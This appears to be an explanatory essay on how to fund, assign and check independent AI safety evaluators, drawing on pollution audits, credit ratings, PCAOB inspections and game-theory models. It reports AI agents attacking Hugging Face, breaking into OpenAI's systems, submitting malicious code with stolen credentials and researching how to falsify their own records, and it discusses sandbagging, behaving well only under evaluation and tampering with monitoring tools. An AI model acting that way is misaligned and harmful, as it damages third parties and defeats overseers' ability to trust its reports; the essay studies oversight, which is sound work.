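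The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the reduction, probably because of how the board punished violations. The board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent where it was below one and a half times the limit. Plants just over the limit had little to fear from an accurate report and didn't cut their pollution.

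The estimate depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings shrinks the reduction from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping them, because those plants had records of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

Accurate reports about AI models would probably have a similarly uneven effect. A developer has a stronger reason to fix a danger if the report would delay a release than if nobody is ready to act on it. Today, an American developer would mainly have to worry about how its customers, the press and the courts respond.

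### Four changes in one package

Every plant in the treatment group received all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The researchers argue that each part depends on the others. If auditors earned more but nobody checked them, they could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. If backchecks were the only change, auditors known for leniency would still attract clients. Random assignment would do little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

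Accuracy pay is a partial exception because it started a year after the rest. Reported pollution in the treatment group fell during the first year as the plants cleaned up. At the start of the second year, it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group, after allowing for the trends in both. Duflo and colleagues infer that the financial incentive itself made reports more accurate, but they stress that this evidence is not experimental. At about the same time, the researchers also showed auditors how the formula scored their first-year readings and reassigned auditors to plants. Some of the jump may therefore have come from the feedback or from a different mix of auditors.

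The evidence that backchecks alone improved accuracy is weaker. Among plants that hired their own auditors, reports became more accurate when one of the auditor's clients had recently been backchecked. The researchers call this finding tentative.

The study estimates that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought about $7,300 in benefits, but it describes these figures as far from definitive. Two years may have been too short for the plants and auditors to find ways around the new system, for example by colluding with the staff who did the backchecks.

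### Shopping for ratings and emission tests

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and the seller of the bond usually pays for the rating, an arrangement called "issuer pays". Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. She fears the same will happen with AI audits.

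Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies of how conflicts of interest affected credit ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt. An internal surveillance team assessed the debt more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between their assessments predicted later downgrades. The agency evidently had people who could assess the debt accurately, so a lack of skill doesn't explain the errors. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

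More competition between credit rating agencies doesn't necessarily make their ratings more accurate. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied the growth of Fitch, which challenged the long dominance of Moody's and Standard & Poor's. As Fitch gained ground, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. The study can't rule out that something else drove both changes, but the pattern is what one would expect if issuers could threaten to switch agencies.

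*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found something similar among garages that test vehicle emissions in New York State. Across about 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages, those with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Test prices were capped, so leniency was one of the few ways garages could compete. This is also a correlation, and areas with many garages may differ in other ways.

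A garage loses little business when one driver leaves, yet the fear of losing drivers seems to have influenced garages' tests. An AI evaluator may have only five or six possible clients, so losing one would do it far more harm. Training more evaluators would relieve the shortage, but if each developer still chooses its own evaluator, it would also make it easier for developers to find a lenient one.

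Using several evaluators has the opposite effect, if they all publish. The researchers and evaluators who signed a September 2026 letter on standards suggested giving several groups the same access as a company's own safety staff, according to Jefferson Public Radio. If three evaluators each have an independent 13 per cent chance of missing the dangerous model, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 per cent.

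### What AI evaluators get from developers

Some AI evaluators work under contract to the developers they evaluate. Other organisations have mixed funding. According to its *Support us* page, the research group Epoch AI gets most of its funding from grants and donations, but it also receives funding from large AI companies such as Google and has contracts with them. Epoch AI created a mathematics benchmark in partnership with OpenAI.

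METR is stricter about its funding. By its own account, it relies on donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and it refuses money from AI companies and donations from employees of the leading ones. But it accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies and competes with them for staff. Barnes explains in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR has to follow the latest safety research closely, which means hiring people who might otherwise work for the developers. The pay developers offer therefore affects how much donors must spend to keep an evaluator independent.

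METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents after they attacked Hugging Face is a useful test of how independent an unpaid evaluator is. According to its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR took no fee but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis, and OpenAI set the period that the investigators could cover. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or the company's plan to prevent a repetition.

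OpenAI had planned to give the team two days on its premises, but invited them back twice when they had questions about the data or found it incomplete, for a total of six days. It also handed over more than a thousand unredacted records of what the agents did and thought. METR believes the wider access greatly improved the report, but OpenAI could have refused it.

The team couldn't question the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't access either. Three people also couldn't read more than a thousand very long records in six days, so they had AI agents do much of the reading. On the forum LessWrong, readers commenting under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* pointed out that METR had mostly used an OpenAI model that had played a minor part in the attack. They quoted a footnote about an agent that had used stolen credentials to submit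 malicious code under an innocent description. The AI that analysed the record didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no specific evidence that the AI had intentionally played it down, but an auditor that uses the audited company's tools also has to check whether those tools report the evidence accurately.

### Who decides what the public reads

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the terms. METR's private version contained more than a hundred excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, so METR paraphrased others. In return, METR could state at the top whether the cuts mattered. It wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. This safeguard takes little effort, and it is useful because readers who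 can't see what was removed at least learn whether the evaluator thinks they should worry.

OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. A change of emphasis can have the same effect as moving the hospital's six break-ins to an appendix. In a footnote, METR disclosed the pressure it was under: its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and its investigators knew they might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. These considerations affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, although METR stands by its substantive conclusions.

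METR says it worried partly that companies would stop inviting outsiders at all, which would be bad for the public as well as for METR. Paying evaluators differently would not remove that pressure. METR still reported unflattering findings to the public, including that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that agents had researched how to falsify their own records.

One reader on LessWrong praised the investigators' work but argued that nobody should call the report independent, since OpenAI could redact it and could refuse access next time. This is a fair objection to the word "independent" but a less persuasive reason to ignore the findings, because a company has little reason to push for findings that embarrass it.

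For its earlier Frontier Risk Report, METR let companies veto non-public evidence but gave them no editorial control. According to the opinion column in Financial Express, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI have since spoken in favour of editorial independence for evaluators. The column proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide which details are too dangerous to publish, and that the public version record the reasons for any cuts. A developer that wanted to hide an embarrassing finding would then have to persuade the reviewer that it was dangerous. Someone other than the developer should appoint and pay the reviewer to protect that independence.

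### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also rely on a company's employees to explain the data and find what is missing. Tomek Korbak was the main technical contact for METR's investigation. OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, shortly before the three published a letter of protest on 8 October 2026. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals (Global News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026), and its sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (quoted in TheZvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

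In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it fired him over how he communicated with METR. He said he received no details and nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI fired him for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

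In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking trade secrets, which he denies. Wang said in the same report that OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She said she had access from earlier work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

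OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns. It told NPR that the three researchers it fired had each broken its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, KJZZ reports. METR declined to comment. OpenAI's research leaders publicly described a "significant breach of trust" that went further than the employees' letter described. They also said the company was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

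Outsiders can't settle the dispute because OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled. Companies need rules about what employees may tell an auditor. But if employees can't tell which conversations were the problem, their safest course is to tell evaluators as little as possible, which would make audits worse even if all three dismissals were justified. The company and the evaluator could reduce this risk by agreeing in writing, before an audit starts, on what staff may share and who decides doubtful cases.

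### Paying from a common fund

Siegel-Singh suggests that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, so that no developer pays its own evaluator directly. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. The proposed pool resembles the central fund in Gujarat, but that fund used money raised for the study, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the audited companies have to finance the fund themselves.

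If contributions are voluntary, a large contributor keeps much of its power. If six developers pay $60 million a year into a fund and one of them provides $25 million, that developer can respond to a report it dislikes by threatening to leave and take more than 40 per cent of the budget with it. The fund's managers might then give more work to evaluators who cause less trouble. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, though companies could still lobby for a lower rate. Government money would shift some of the fund's dependence from developers to politicians, who may want their country's AI companies to succeed.

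A fund also achieves little if the developer still chooses the evaluator. Duflo and colleagues point out that fixed pay from a central pool still leaves plants a reason to shop for favourable auditors unless someone else assigns them. Random assignment was easy in Gujarat, where dozens of certified firms could do much the same work, but AI evaluators are few and specialised. An expert in hacking may be unable to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a developer could reasonably object to an evaluator who also works for a rival. A practical version might draw at random from qualified evaluators without such conflicts, but for some tests there may be only one or two.

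New evaluators also need time to learn how a developer's systems work. For fields where this takes a lot of effort, such as financial auditing, the researchers suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year. Longer assignments reduce that effort, but they also give the auditor and the company being audited more time to become close.

Setting the fee is also difficult. In Gujarat the researchers could calculate it from the board's standard charges for taking samples. AI evaluation has no such price list, and a flat fee rewards evaluators for doing less work. Suppose each attempt to break into the hospital network costs an evaluator $5,000. Running ten attempts instead of forty saves the evaluator $150,000 but makes it much more likely to miss something. The fund would therefore need to specify the number of attempts or pay for each one separately, and check that the evaluator ran them.

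Even a well-run fund can't buy everything an evaluator needs. It could pay for the use of models that are on sale, so evaluators would no longer rely on free credits. But unreleased models, internal records and time with staff are not for sale, and a developer that dislikes an evaluator can provide less of them. The fund's terms could require each developer to give any assigned evaluator the same minimum access, and a law could penalize refusal. This requirement would also need to be enforced. In Gujarat, a plant that filed no audit risked being closed and losing its water and electricity, yet about three in ten plants filed none in each year of the experiment. Some of them had closed or turned out to be ineligible, but others chose to take the risk.

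## Checking the audits again

An evaluator paid from a neutral fund may still run too few tests or soften its report, and the fund's managers won't know unless somebody checks. In Gujarat, engineering colleges checked auditors' work by measuring pollution at the same factories again. An overseer can also read an auditor's working papers, or publish how often each auditor's work falls short.

All of these raise q, the chance that a suppressed finding comes to light. It equals the probability that the overseer picks the audit multiplied by the probability that it then recognises what is wrong. If an overseer re-examines one audit in five and recognises half of the suppressed findings in those audits, q is 10 per cent. The overseer can raise q by checking more audits, checking them more thoroughly, or choosing the audits where trouble is most likely.

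### How inspectors examine a financial audit

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. More than 1,600 audit firms around the world have registered with it, according to the PCAOB's *Investor Bulletin* (2025). The board inspects firms annually if they have more than 100 clients listed in the United States, and most others at least once every three years.

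Under the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, inspectors choose some of a firm's completed audits and which parts of each to examine, such as how the auditor checked the client's revenue. They choose mainly by risk and partly at random, and the firm has no say. They then read the auditor's working papers for those parts and interview the people who did the work.

If something looks wrong, the inspectors discuss it with the firm and may read more documents. If they still see a problem, they send a written comment, and the firm can reply in writing. The board then decides whether to include the problem in its report. The most serious category covers audits in which the firm gave its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The share of inspected audits with such a problem is the firm's deficiency rate. The board publishes these deficiencies but identifies each client only by a letter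 of the alphabet.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) keeps its criticism of an audit firm's quality controls secret if the firm deals with it to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. On 1 September 2026, PCAOB (2026) published previously withheld parts of two earlier reports because that deadline had passed without a satisfactory fix. The threat of publication gives a firm a reason to fix the problem, though its clients may go a year without knowing about it.

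Inspectors see the auditor's files and the client's public disclosures, but they have no direct access to the client's accounts or managers, so they often can't tell whether the accounts were wrong. An auditor may have reached the right opinion by luck on thin evidence, or been deceived despite keeping a thick file. A deficiency therefore doesn't show that the auditor missed an error, and the absence of one doesn't show that the accounts were right. The colleges in Gujarat tested whether a reading was right, while the PCAOB mostly tests whether the auditor had good grounds for an opinion.

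In the hospital case, an inspector who read the evaluator's logs would notice six break-ins missing from the report. But if the developer had supplied a weaker model for the test, the logs would look sound, and only a new test on the right model would expose the substitution.

### Evidence that inspections improve audits

The effect of PCAOB inspections is hard to measure because the law requires the board to inspect every firm that audits companies listed in the United States. But some foreign governments have barred its inspectors. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux 2016) used these bans to compare auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors whom the board could inspect did better work by several measures. For example, they more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls.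 Countries that keep inspectors out may differ from the rest in other ways, so the comparison isn't as clean as the random assignment in Gujarat.

DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, looked at what auditors did after inspectors criticised them. American auditors of large listed companies also judge the client's internal controls, the procedures meant to keep errors out of its accounts. They give an adverse opinion when they find a serious weakness in those controls. The published version of the study allows for lasting differences between audit firms and for changes that affected all of them in a given year, so it tests whether a firm changed more when inspectors had found more wrong with its work.

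Firms with higher rates of deficiencies in these audits went on to issue more adverse opinions. DeFond and Lennox found that the additional adverse opinions went to clients that deserved them, which suggests the firms had not simply become more cautious and failed sound clients along with weak ones. Audit fees also rose, as one would expect if the auditors were doing more work.

Audit firms had reason to resist, because higher fees and adverse opinions both make a client more likely to dismiss its auditor. Clients also don't seem to punish bad inspection results. DeFond and Lennox cite earlier research that found little evidence of American companies switching auditors after a critical report. Publishing deficiency rates may therefore put less market pressure on auditors than one might hope, and the auditors probably changed because they expected the inspectors to return.

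An auditor could also improve only the files that inspectors are likely to open. In *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality for non-US-listed foreign clients?*, Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017) tested this with companies from 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but shared an auditor with companies that were. Audits of the companies not listed in the United States improved after the auditor's first inspection, by more than they had under the threat of inspection alone. Inspectors had no reason to open those files, so the auditors must have changed some general habits.

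The audit firms' own internal inspections are less encouraging. Aobdia, in *Audit Firm Internal Governance, Auditor Behavior, and Financial Reporting Quality*, used confidential PCAOB data and found that partners could often predict when their firm would inspect them and which of their audits it would choose. Their teams put extra effort into that audit. According to *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, teams returned to their old level of effort after a good rating, but a bad rating led them to work harder for that client in later years. An overseer who always re-tests an evaluator's most prominent audit of the year should expect the evaluator to put extra effort into that audit too.

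### The sharp fall in deficiency rates

The PCAOB published its latest reports on the six largest firms in August 2026. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these deficiency rates:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
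| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

For the first four firms together, the rate fell from 20 to 8 per cent in a single year. EY attributes its own drop to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the board, is sceptical. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he puts the odds of random variation producing a drop like EY's at 1 in 6,000, and suspects that the overseer may have become more lenient.

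The calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether audits improved or inspections became more lenient. Inspectors also choose most files by risk, so a change in how they choose could change the rate. The low figure is less unusual when earlier years are included. Kramer's comparison starts in 2022, but the four firms' combined rate was 12 per cent in 2020 and 16 per cent in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025).

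Kramer suspects that firms may have persuaded the board to remove findings before publication. A firm has 30 days to challenge a draft report, and the board may change it. The firm can then ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board, to review the final version. Kramer points to the dates on the four firms' reports, which were all the same in 2025 but spread over nine weeks in 2026, with EY's last. He concedes that he is speculating, and outsiders can't check because the drafts are confidential by law. If Congress required the board to publish how many findings its inspectors proposed and how many it dropped after a challenge, readers could judge for themselves without learning any client's name.

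The board is also in a weak position. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. It also cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4 per cent to $362 million and the chair's pay by 52 per cent, CFO Dive reported. In November 2026 the board adopted a budget of $350 million for 2027, which needs the SEC's approval (Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). Politicians can threaten to withdraw the board's money, but audit firms can't, because listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee.

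The PCAOB's inspections are changing as well. In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, the new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, argued in June 2026 that inspectors learn too little about how a whole firm works from a small, non-statistical sample of files. He wants them to concentrate on each firm's system of quality control and use individual files to confirm how it operates. This is reasonable, since one bad system can spoil hundreds of audits. But a system of quality control consists largely of procedures, and these can't guarantee that an auditor won't soften a finding.

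Whether inspectors keep finding deficient audits depends heavily on how many files they open. In 2025 they reviewed 64 at each of the four largest firms. In discussion slides that the board has not adopted, PCAOB staff suggest reviewing 10 to 25 at a large firm with lower risks and 25 to 60 at one with higher risks, plus some targeted reviews. If 8 per cent of a firm's audits are deficient, a random sample of ten files will include none of them 43 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent of the time for a sample of 64.

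In June the board also proposed dropping a rule requiring the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. If inspectors will rely more on those controls, this seems a poor time to stop requiring an independent opinion of them.

### Joint assessments of medical-device certifiers

In the European Union, most medical devices that carry more than a low risk need approval from a notified body, a certifier that a national authority designates. Manufacturers choose and pay their certifier, which can be in any member state. A national authority that supervises its certifiers leniently can therefore bring them business from abroad, while patients everywhere bear the risk. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that the manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with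 industrial silicone. A German certifier had approved the company's quality system.

In 2013 the European Union introduced joint assessments. Experts from the European Commission and other countries' authorities now join the national authority when it examines a certifier's staff, procedures and files. These experts have less reason than the national authority to protect the certifier. The number of medical device certifiers, known as notified bodies, fell from about 80 in 2012 to fewer than 60 within roughly five years. Some lost all or part of their designation, but others gave it up or merged, so the fall doesn't show how many certifiers were bad.

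The scrutiny left manufacturers short of certifiers. Every certifier had to apply again under stricter rules adopted in 2017, and too few were approved in time. The Union extended the manufacturers' deadlines in 2023, partly for that reason. AI has far fewer evaluators, so an overseer that disqualified two or three might leave nobody able to test for a particular danger. Developers would then have a good argument for postponing the tests.

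### Repeating an AI audit

The colleges in Gujarat had to return within a couple of weeks because a factory's emissions change. An AI model can be copied exactly, so a developer could store the audited version and let an overseer test it a year later.

But the copy must include more than the model itself. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a model can behave differently when a developer changes its instructions, its filters or the tools it can use. They call this configuration drift. Suppose the second evaluator in the hospital case sees no break-ins because the developer has since added a filter. The original report was still right about the system as it stood in the spring. To check that report later, an overseer needs the spring settings and the original evaluator's prompts and software.

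Results vary even when the system is identical. Suppose the first evaluator counted six break-ins in forty attempts and the second counts two in forty. If the model's real success rate is the same both times, eight break-ins will be split at least this unevenly about one time in four. The overseer shouldn't accuse anyone over this difference, but should ask for several hundred more attempts. This is tedious but usually possible.

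Repeating a test doesn't help if the model recognises it. A model that behaves well only when it detects an evaluation, or deliberately performs below its ability (known as sandbagging), may produce the same reassuring result for every evaluator who uses the same set-up. The repeat would then confirm a wrong report. An overseer therefore needs either a second test that looks different to the model, such as one built from records of ordinary use, or an examination of the model's internal workings. The same problem arose when audit partners knew which file the inspectors would open, although here the model being audited, rather than the auditor, predicts the check.

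For some dangers, there is no agreed right answer to check a report against. Two evaluators can agree on what a model wrote to a lonely user but disagree about whether it was manipulative. An overseer can have several experts grade the same transcripts without seeing the original verdict. If they mostly agree with one another and disagree with the evaluator, the verdict looks wrong. If they are evenly divided, the evaluator can be held accountable only for whether it explained its criteria and reported the doubt.

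In such cases an overseer can still check the audit's procedure, but can't infer from a well-run audit that its conclusion is correct. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) examines both how an organisation built a system and how the system performs, because each gives incomplete evidence. The researchers tried their method on a tool that tags business documents and on one that allocates housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. They do not claim to have established that a good process causes good results.

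### What an auditor could have known

How much an evaluator should have found depends on how much it could see, which Brundage and colleagues propose describing with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Several of the co-authors work for evaluators, including METR, and would gain from more auditing, but the scheme includes a candid account of what audits miss.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What can still escape |
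|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents | Dangers that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the documents | Abilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the system's internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; differences between policy and practice | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs |
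| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models and relevant decisions | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring tools |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, several independent teams, short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

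In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if investment began soon.

Whether an auditor was negligent in missing something can depend on the level of the audit. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of what the developer tells it at face value, so the developer is to blame if it hid a more dangerous internal model. An AAL-3 auditor can examine any system or decision, so missing a large undisclosed model would be hard to excuse.

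An evaluator can also be at fault for claiming too much. Suppose it tests a developer's public chatbot for three weeks, finds nothing alarming and writes that the company's AI is safe. An internal version with fewer restrictions, however, can break into the hospital. The test results are accurate, but they cover only the public chatbot and don't support a conclusion about all the company's AI. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. Their sample conclusion for AAL-1 avoids it by stating the length of the test, the type of access and the one ability tested. An overseer can catch this error by comparing the report with the terms of access, without running the model.

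### When a missed finding is the evaluator's fault

Suppose an evaluator reports no break-ins in forty attempts, and an overseer later repeats the test 400 times on the stored copy of the model. If the model breaks in 20 times, its success rate is about 5 per cent, and one honest audit in eight would still record no break-ins in forty attempts. If it breaks in 60 times, the rate is about 15 per cent, and fewer than one honest audit in 600 would record none, so the evaluator should have to explain its result.

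A difference between the original audit and the overseer's repeat may have a good explanation. The developer may have supplied a different version of the model, or the overseer may have drawn out hidden abilities with a technique that nobody knew at the time of the audit. A fair repeat would use only the access and methods the original evaluator had. The overseer can then run a second test with all the access and methods it has now, to learn how dangerous the model is, and keep that result out of the evaluator's record.

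If these explanations fail, the overseer knows that the report was wrong but not why. The original logs can help explain the error. Six break-ins in the log and none in the report suggest suppression, whereas a log full of crashed test runs suggests carelessness. Evaluators should therefore store the original logs with someone else as soon as a test ends, before anyone drafts a conclusion or receives comments on it.

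Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The PCAOB's recent history suggests that an overseer whose board and budget depend on the government of the day may become lenient even without pressure from the auditors. The PCAOB can compare firms on 64 audits each, whereas an AI evaluator might complete only five a year.

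With so few audits, the overseer could read every audit's logs and report, and repeat the tests for a random share of them. Brundage and colleagues estimate very loosely that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. If a repeat costs as much as the original, repeating one audit in five would add $60,000 to $120,000 to the average cost of an audit. A repeat should usually be cheaper because the test already exists. The overseer would still need the developer to hand over the stored copy.

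## Paying regulators for what they detect or miss

Once an overseer can show that an audit missed something, it can make the auditor's pay depend on that. A bounty incentive pays the auditor only when it catches unsafe conduct. A vigilant incentive pays the auditor regularly but takes the money back if it missed unsafe conduct. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) argue that bounties would leave the market without good auditors, even though they look like the better bargain because the government pays only when an auditor finds something.

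The checkers in their model are private bodies that a government licenses and that AI companies must hire before releasing an AI model. The 2023 paper calls them private regulators, but the journal version, *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024), calls them auditors and renames the bounty an "adversarial incentive".

### The auditor moves first

The auditor first chooses between high and low quality, and the government can't tell which it chose. High quality means paying for the tools and people needed to examine the newest models, which costs the auditor 1 unit of money more than low quality. In the main example, a high-quality auditor catches unsafe conduct 60 per cent of the time and a low-quality auditor never does.

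Companies can see what kind of auditor they have before they decide how to develop their models. A company may always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only under a high-quality auditor. Skipping safety work gets a model to market sooner, but it risks a disaster in which the company loses its prize. If the auditor catches an unsafe company, it slows that company to half the speed of a safe one.

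The government pays 1.2 units per company, as a bounty or as a vigilant incentive. The auditor then earns:

| What companies do | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most because it describes companies that adapt to their auditor. Under a bounty, a high-quality auditor deters all of them from acting unsafely, so it finds nothing to report and loses the 1 unit it spent. A low-quality auditor earns 0, so auditors choose low quality and companies stay unsafe. A larger bounty doesn't help, because even though one above 1.67 units would make high quality profitable while companies were unsafe, the auditor would lose 1 unit again once they became safe.

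Under a vigilant incentive, a high-quality auditor that deters all companies from acting unsafely keeps its payment of 1.2 units and makes a profit of 0.2. Companies with a low-quality auditor act unsafely, and the government finds out and takes the payment back, which leaves that auditor with 0 and makes high quality the better choice now.

The figure of −0.57 comes from a formula that squares the detection rate, as if the auditor had to catch two rival companies to keep its money. It would catch both 36 per cent of the time, and 0.36 × 1.2 − 1 is about −0.57.

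### How large the payment has to be

Call the payment g, the auditor's other profit r (with H for high quality and L for low), and the low-quality detection rate p. When companies adapt to their auditor, high quality pays if

r_H + g > r_L + g × p², or g > (r_L − r_H) / (1 − p²).

When r_H is −1 and r_L and p are both 0, the payment only has to exceed 1, the extra cost of good auditing. If a low-quality auditor caught half of all unsafe conduct, the payment would have to exceed 1.33, so 1.2 would no longer be enough. Better auditing therefore requires a larger payment when low-quality auditors are already fairly good, and the improvement also matters less.

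A government could combine the two incentives, but Bova et al. found that auditing collapsed when 20 per cent of the payment was a bounty and survived when the share was 10 per cent. This is probably because only the vigilant part pays out once companies behave. With a total payment of 1.2, that part is 0.96 under a 20 per cent bounty, which is less than the cost of high-quality auditing, and 1.08 under a 10 per cent bounty, which is more. A larger total payment should therefore sustain auditing even with the 20 per cent bounty, though the bounty itself would still have no effect.

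The researchers also simulated 50 auditors and 50 companies that learn by imitation instead of calculating. They tend to copy whoever earns more, and occasionally one tries something new. Under bounties, the auditors settled on low quality. Under vigilant incentives, many chose high quality, but not all, because once companies have drifted into being safe whatever the auditor does, a lazy auditor earns 1.2 and a careful one 0.2 (first row of the table). Auditors then slacken, and unsafe companies reappear.

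When Bova et al. cut the number of AI companies in their model from 50 to 10, fewer auditors chose high quality in the situations where it was needed. That is a concern for advanced AI, where only six companies signed the September pledge to work with outside auditors.

### When good auditing slows companies too much

Bova and colleagues call it over-regulation when auditors slow companies down although society would gain from letting them take the risk. Whether society would gain depends on the chance that an unsafe company causes a disaster and on how many times faster it works than a safe one (s). When the prize is large, the companies' payoffs imply that society prefers safety if the risk is above 1 − 1/s, but that unregulated companies choose safety only if it is above 1 − 1/(3s). With s at 1.5, those thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Both versions of the paper print the inequalities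 the wrong way round, but their example, with a risk of 60 per cent, fits only the direction given here.

Auditors are useful between the two thresholds. Below the lower one, a good auditor only slows down companies that society would rather leave alone. Vigilant incentives limit this harm because companies below that threshold tend to be unsafe whatever the auditor does, so a careful auditor earns −0.57 and gives up. A much larger payment would keep it auditing, so Bova and colleagues recommend paying only a little more than the minimum.

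Bova and colleagues also consider a government regulator that has the same 60 per cent detection rate and never gives up. Unlike the auditors, it deters all the unsafe conduct between the thresholds, but it over-regulates far more than they do below the thresholds. The paper concludes that private auditors handle uncertainty about the risk better because they can fail.

This conclusion depends on a narrow measure of social welfare. The basic model adds up only the companies' payoffs, and a disaster hurts only the company that caused it. If unsafe development is four times as fast as safe development, a 50 per cent risk of disaster is worth taking under this model. Bova and colleagues use figures like these to illustrate the case of language models, and infer that auditing them would mostly be over-regulation.

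When the model also includes harm to outsiders equal to 20 per cent of the benefit of having the technology early, auditing does considerably more good. If the harm is large enough, over-regulation stops being an important concern. Giving up, which auditors tend to do, is then much less attractive. Companies may ignore their auditors because the race is so tempting, while the public bears most of the danger.

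### Users who watch the regulator

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, add a third group, the users, who decide whether to adopt AI at all. Their regulators may be public agencies or private firms, and they receive funding only when users adopt AI. A diligent regulator bears a cost c to monitor developers and a further cost v to punish an unsafe one. If a share x of users adopt AI and a share y of developers are safe, the payoff of a diligent regulator minus that of a lax one is

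−c − x(1 − y)v.

This is negative whatever users and developers do, because diligence always costs c, punishment costs extra, and a lax regulator gets the same funding. Heavier penalties for developers don't help, because no regulator has a reason to impose them. If unsafe AI harms its users, the simulated society ends up with lax regulators, unsafe developers and no adoption.

Suppose the government now pays the regulator a reward b for each unsafe developer it catches. The difference becomes

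−c + x(1 − y)(b − v).

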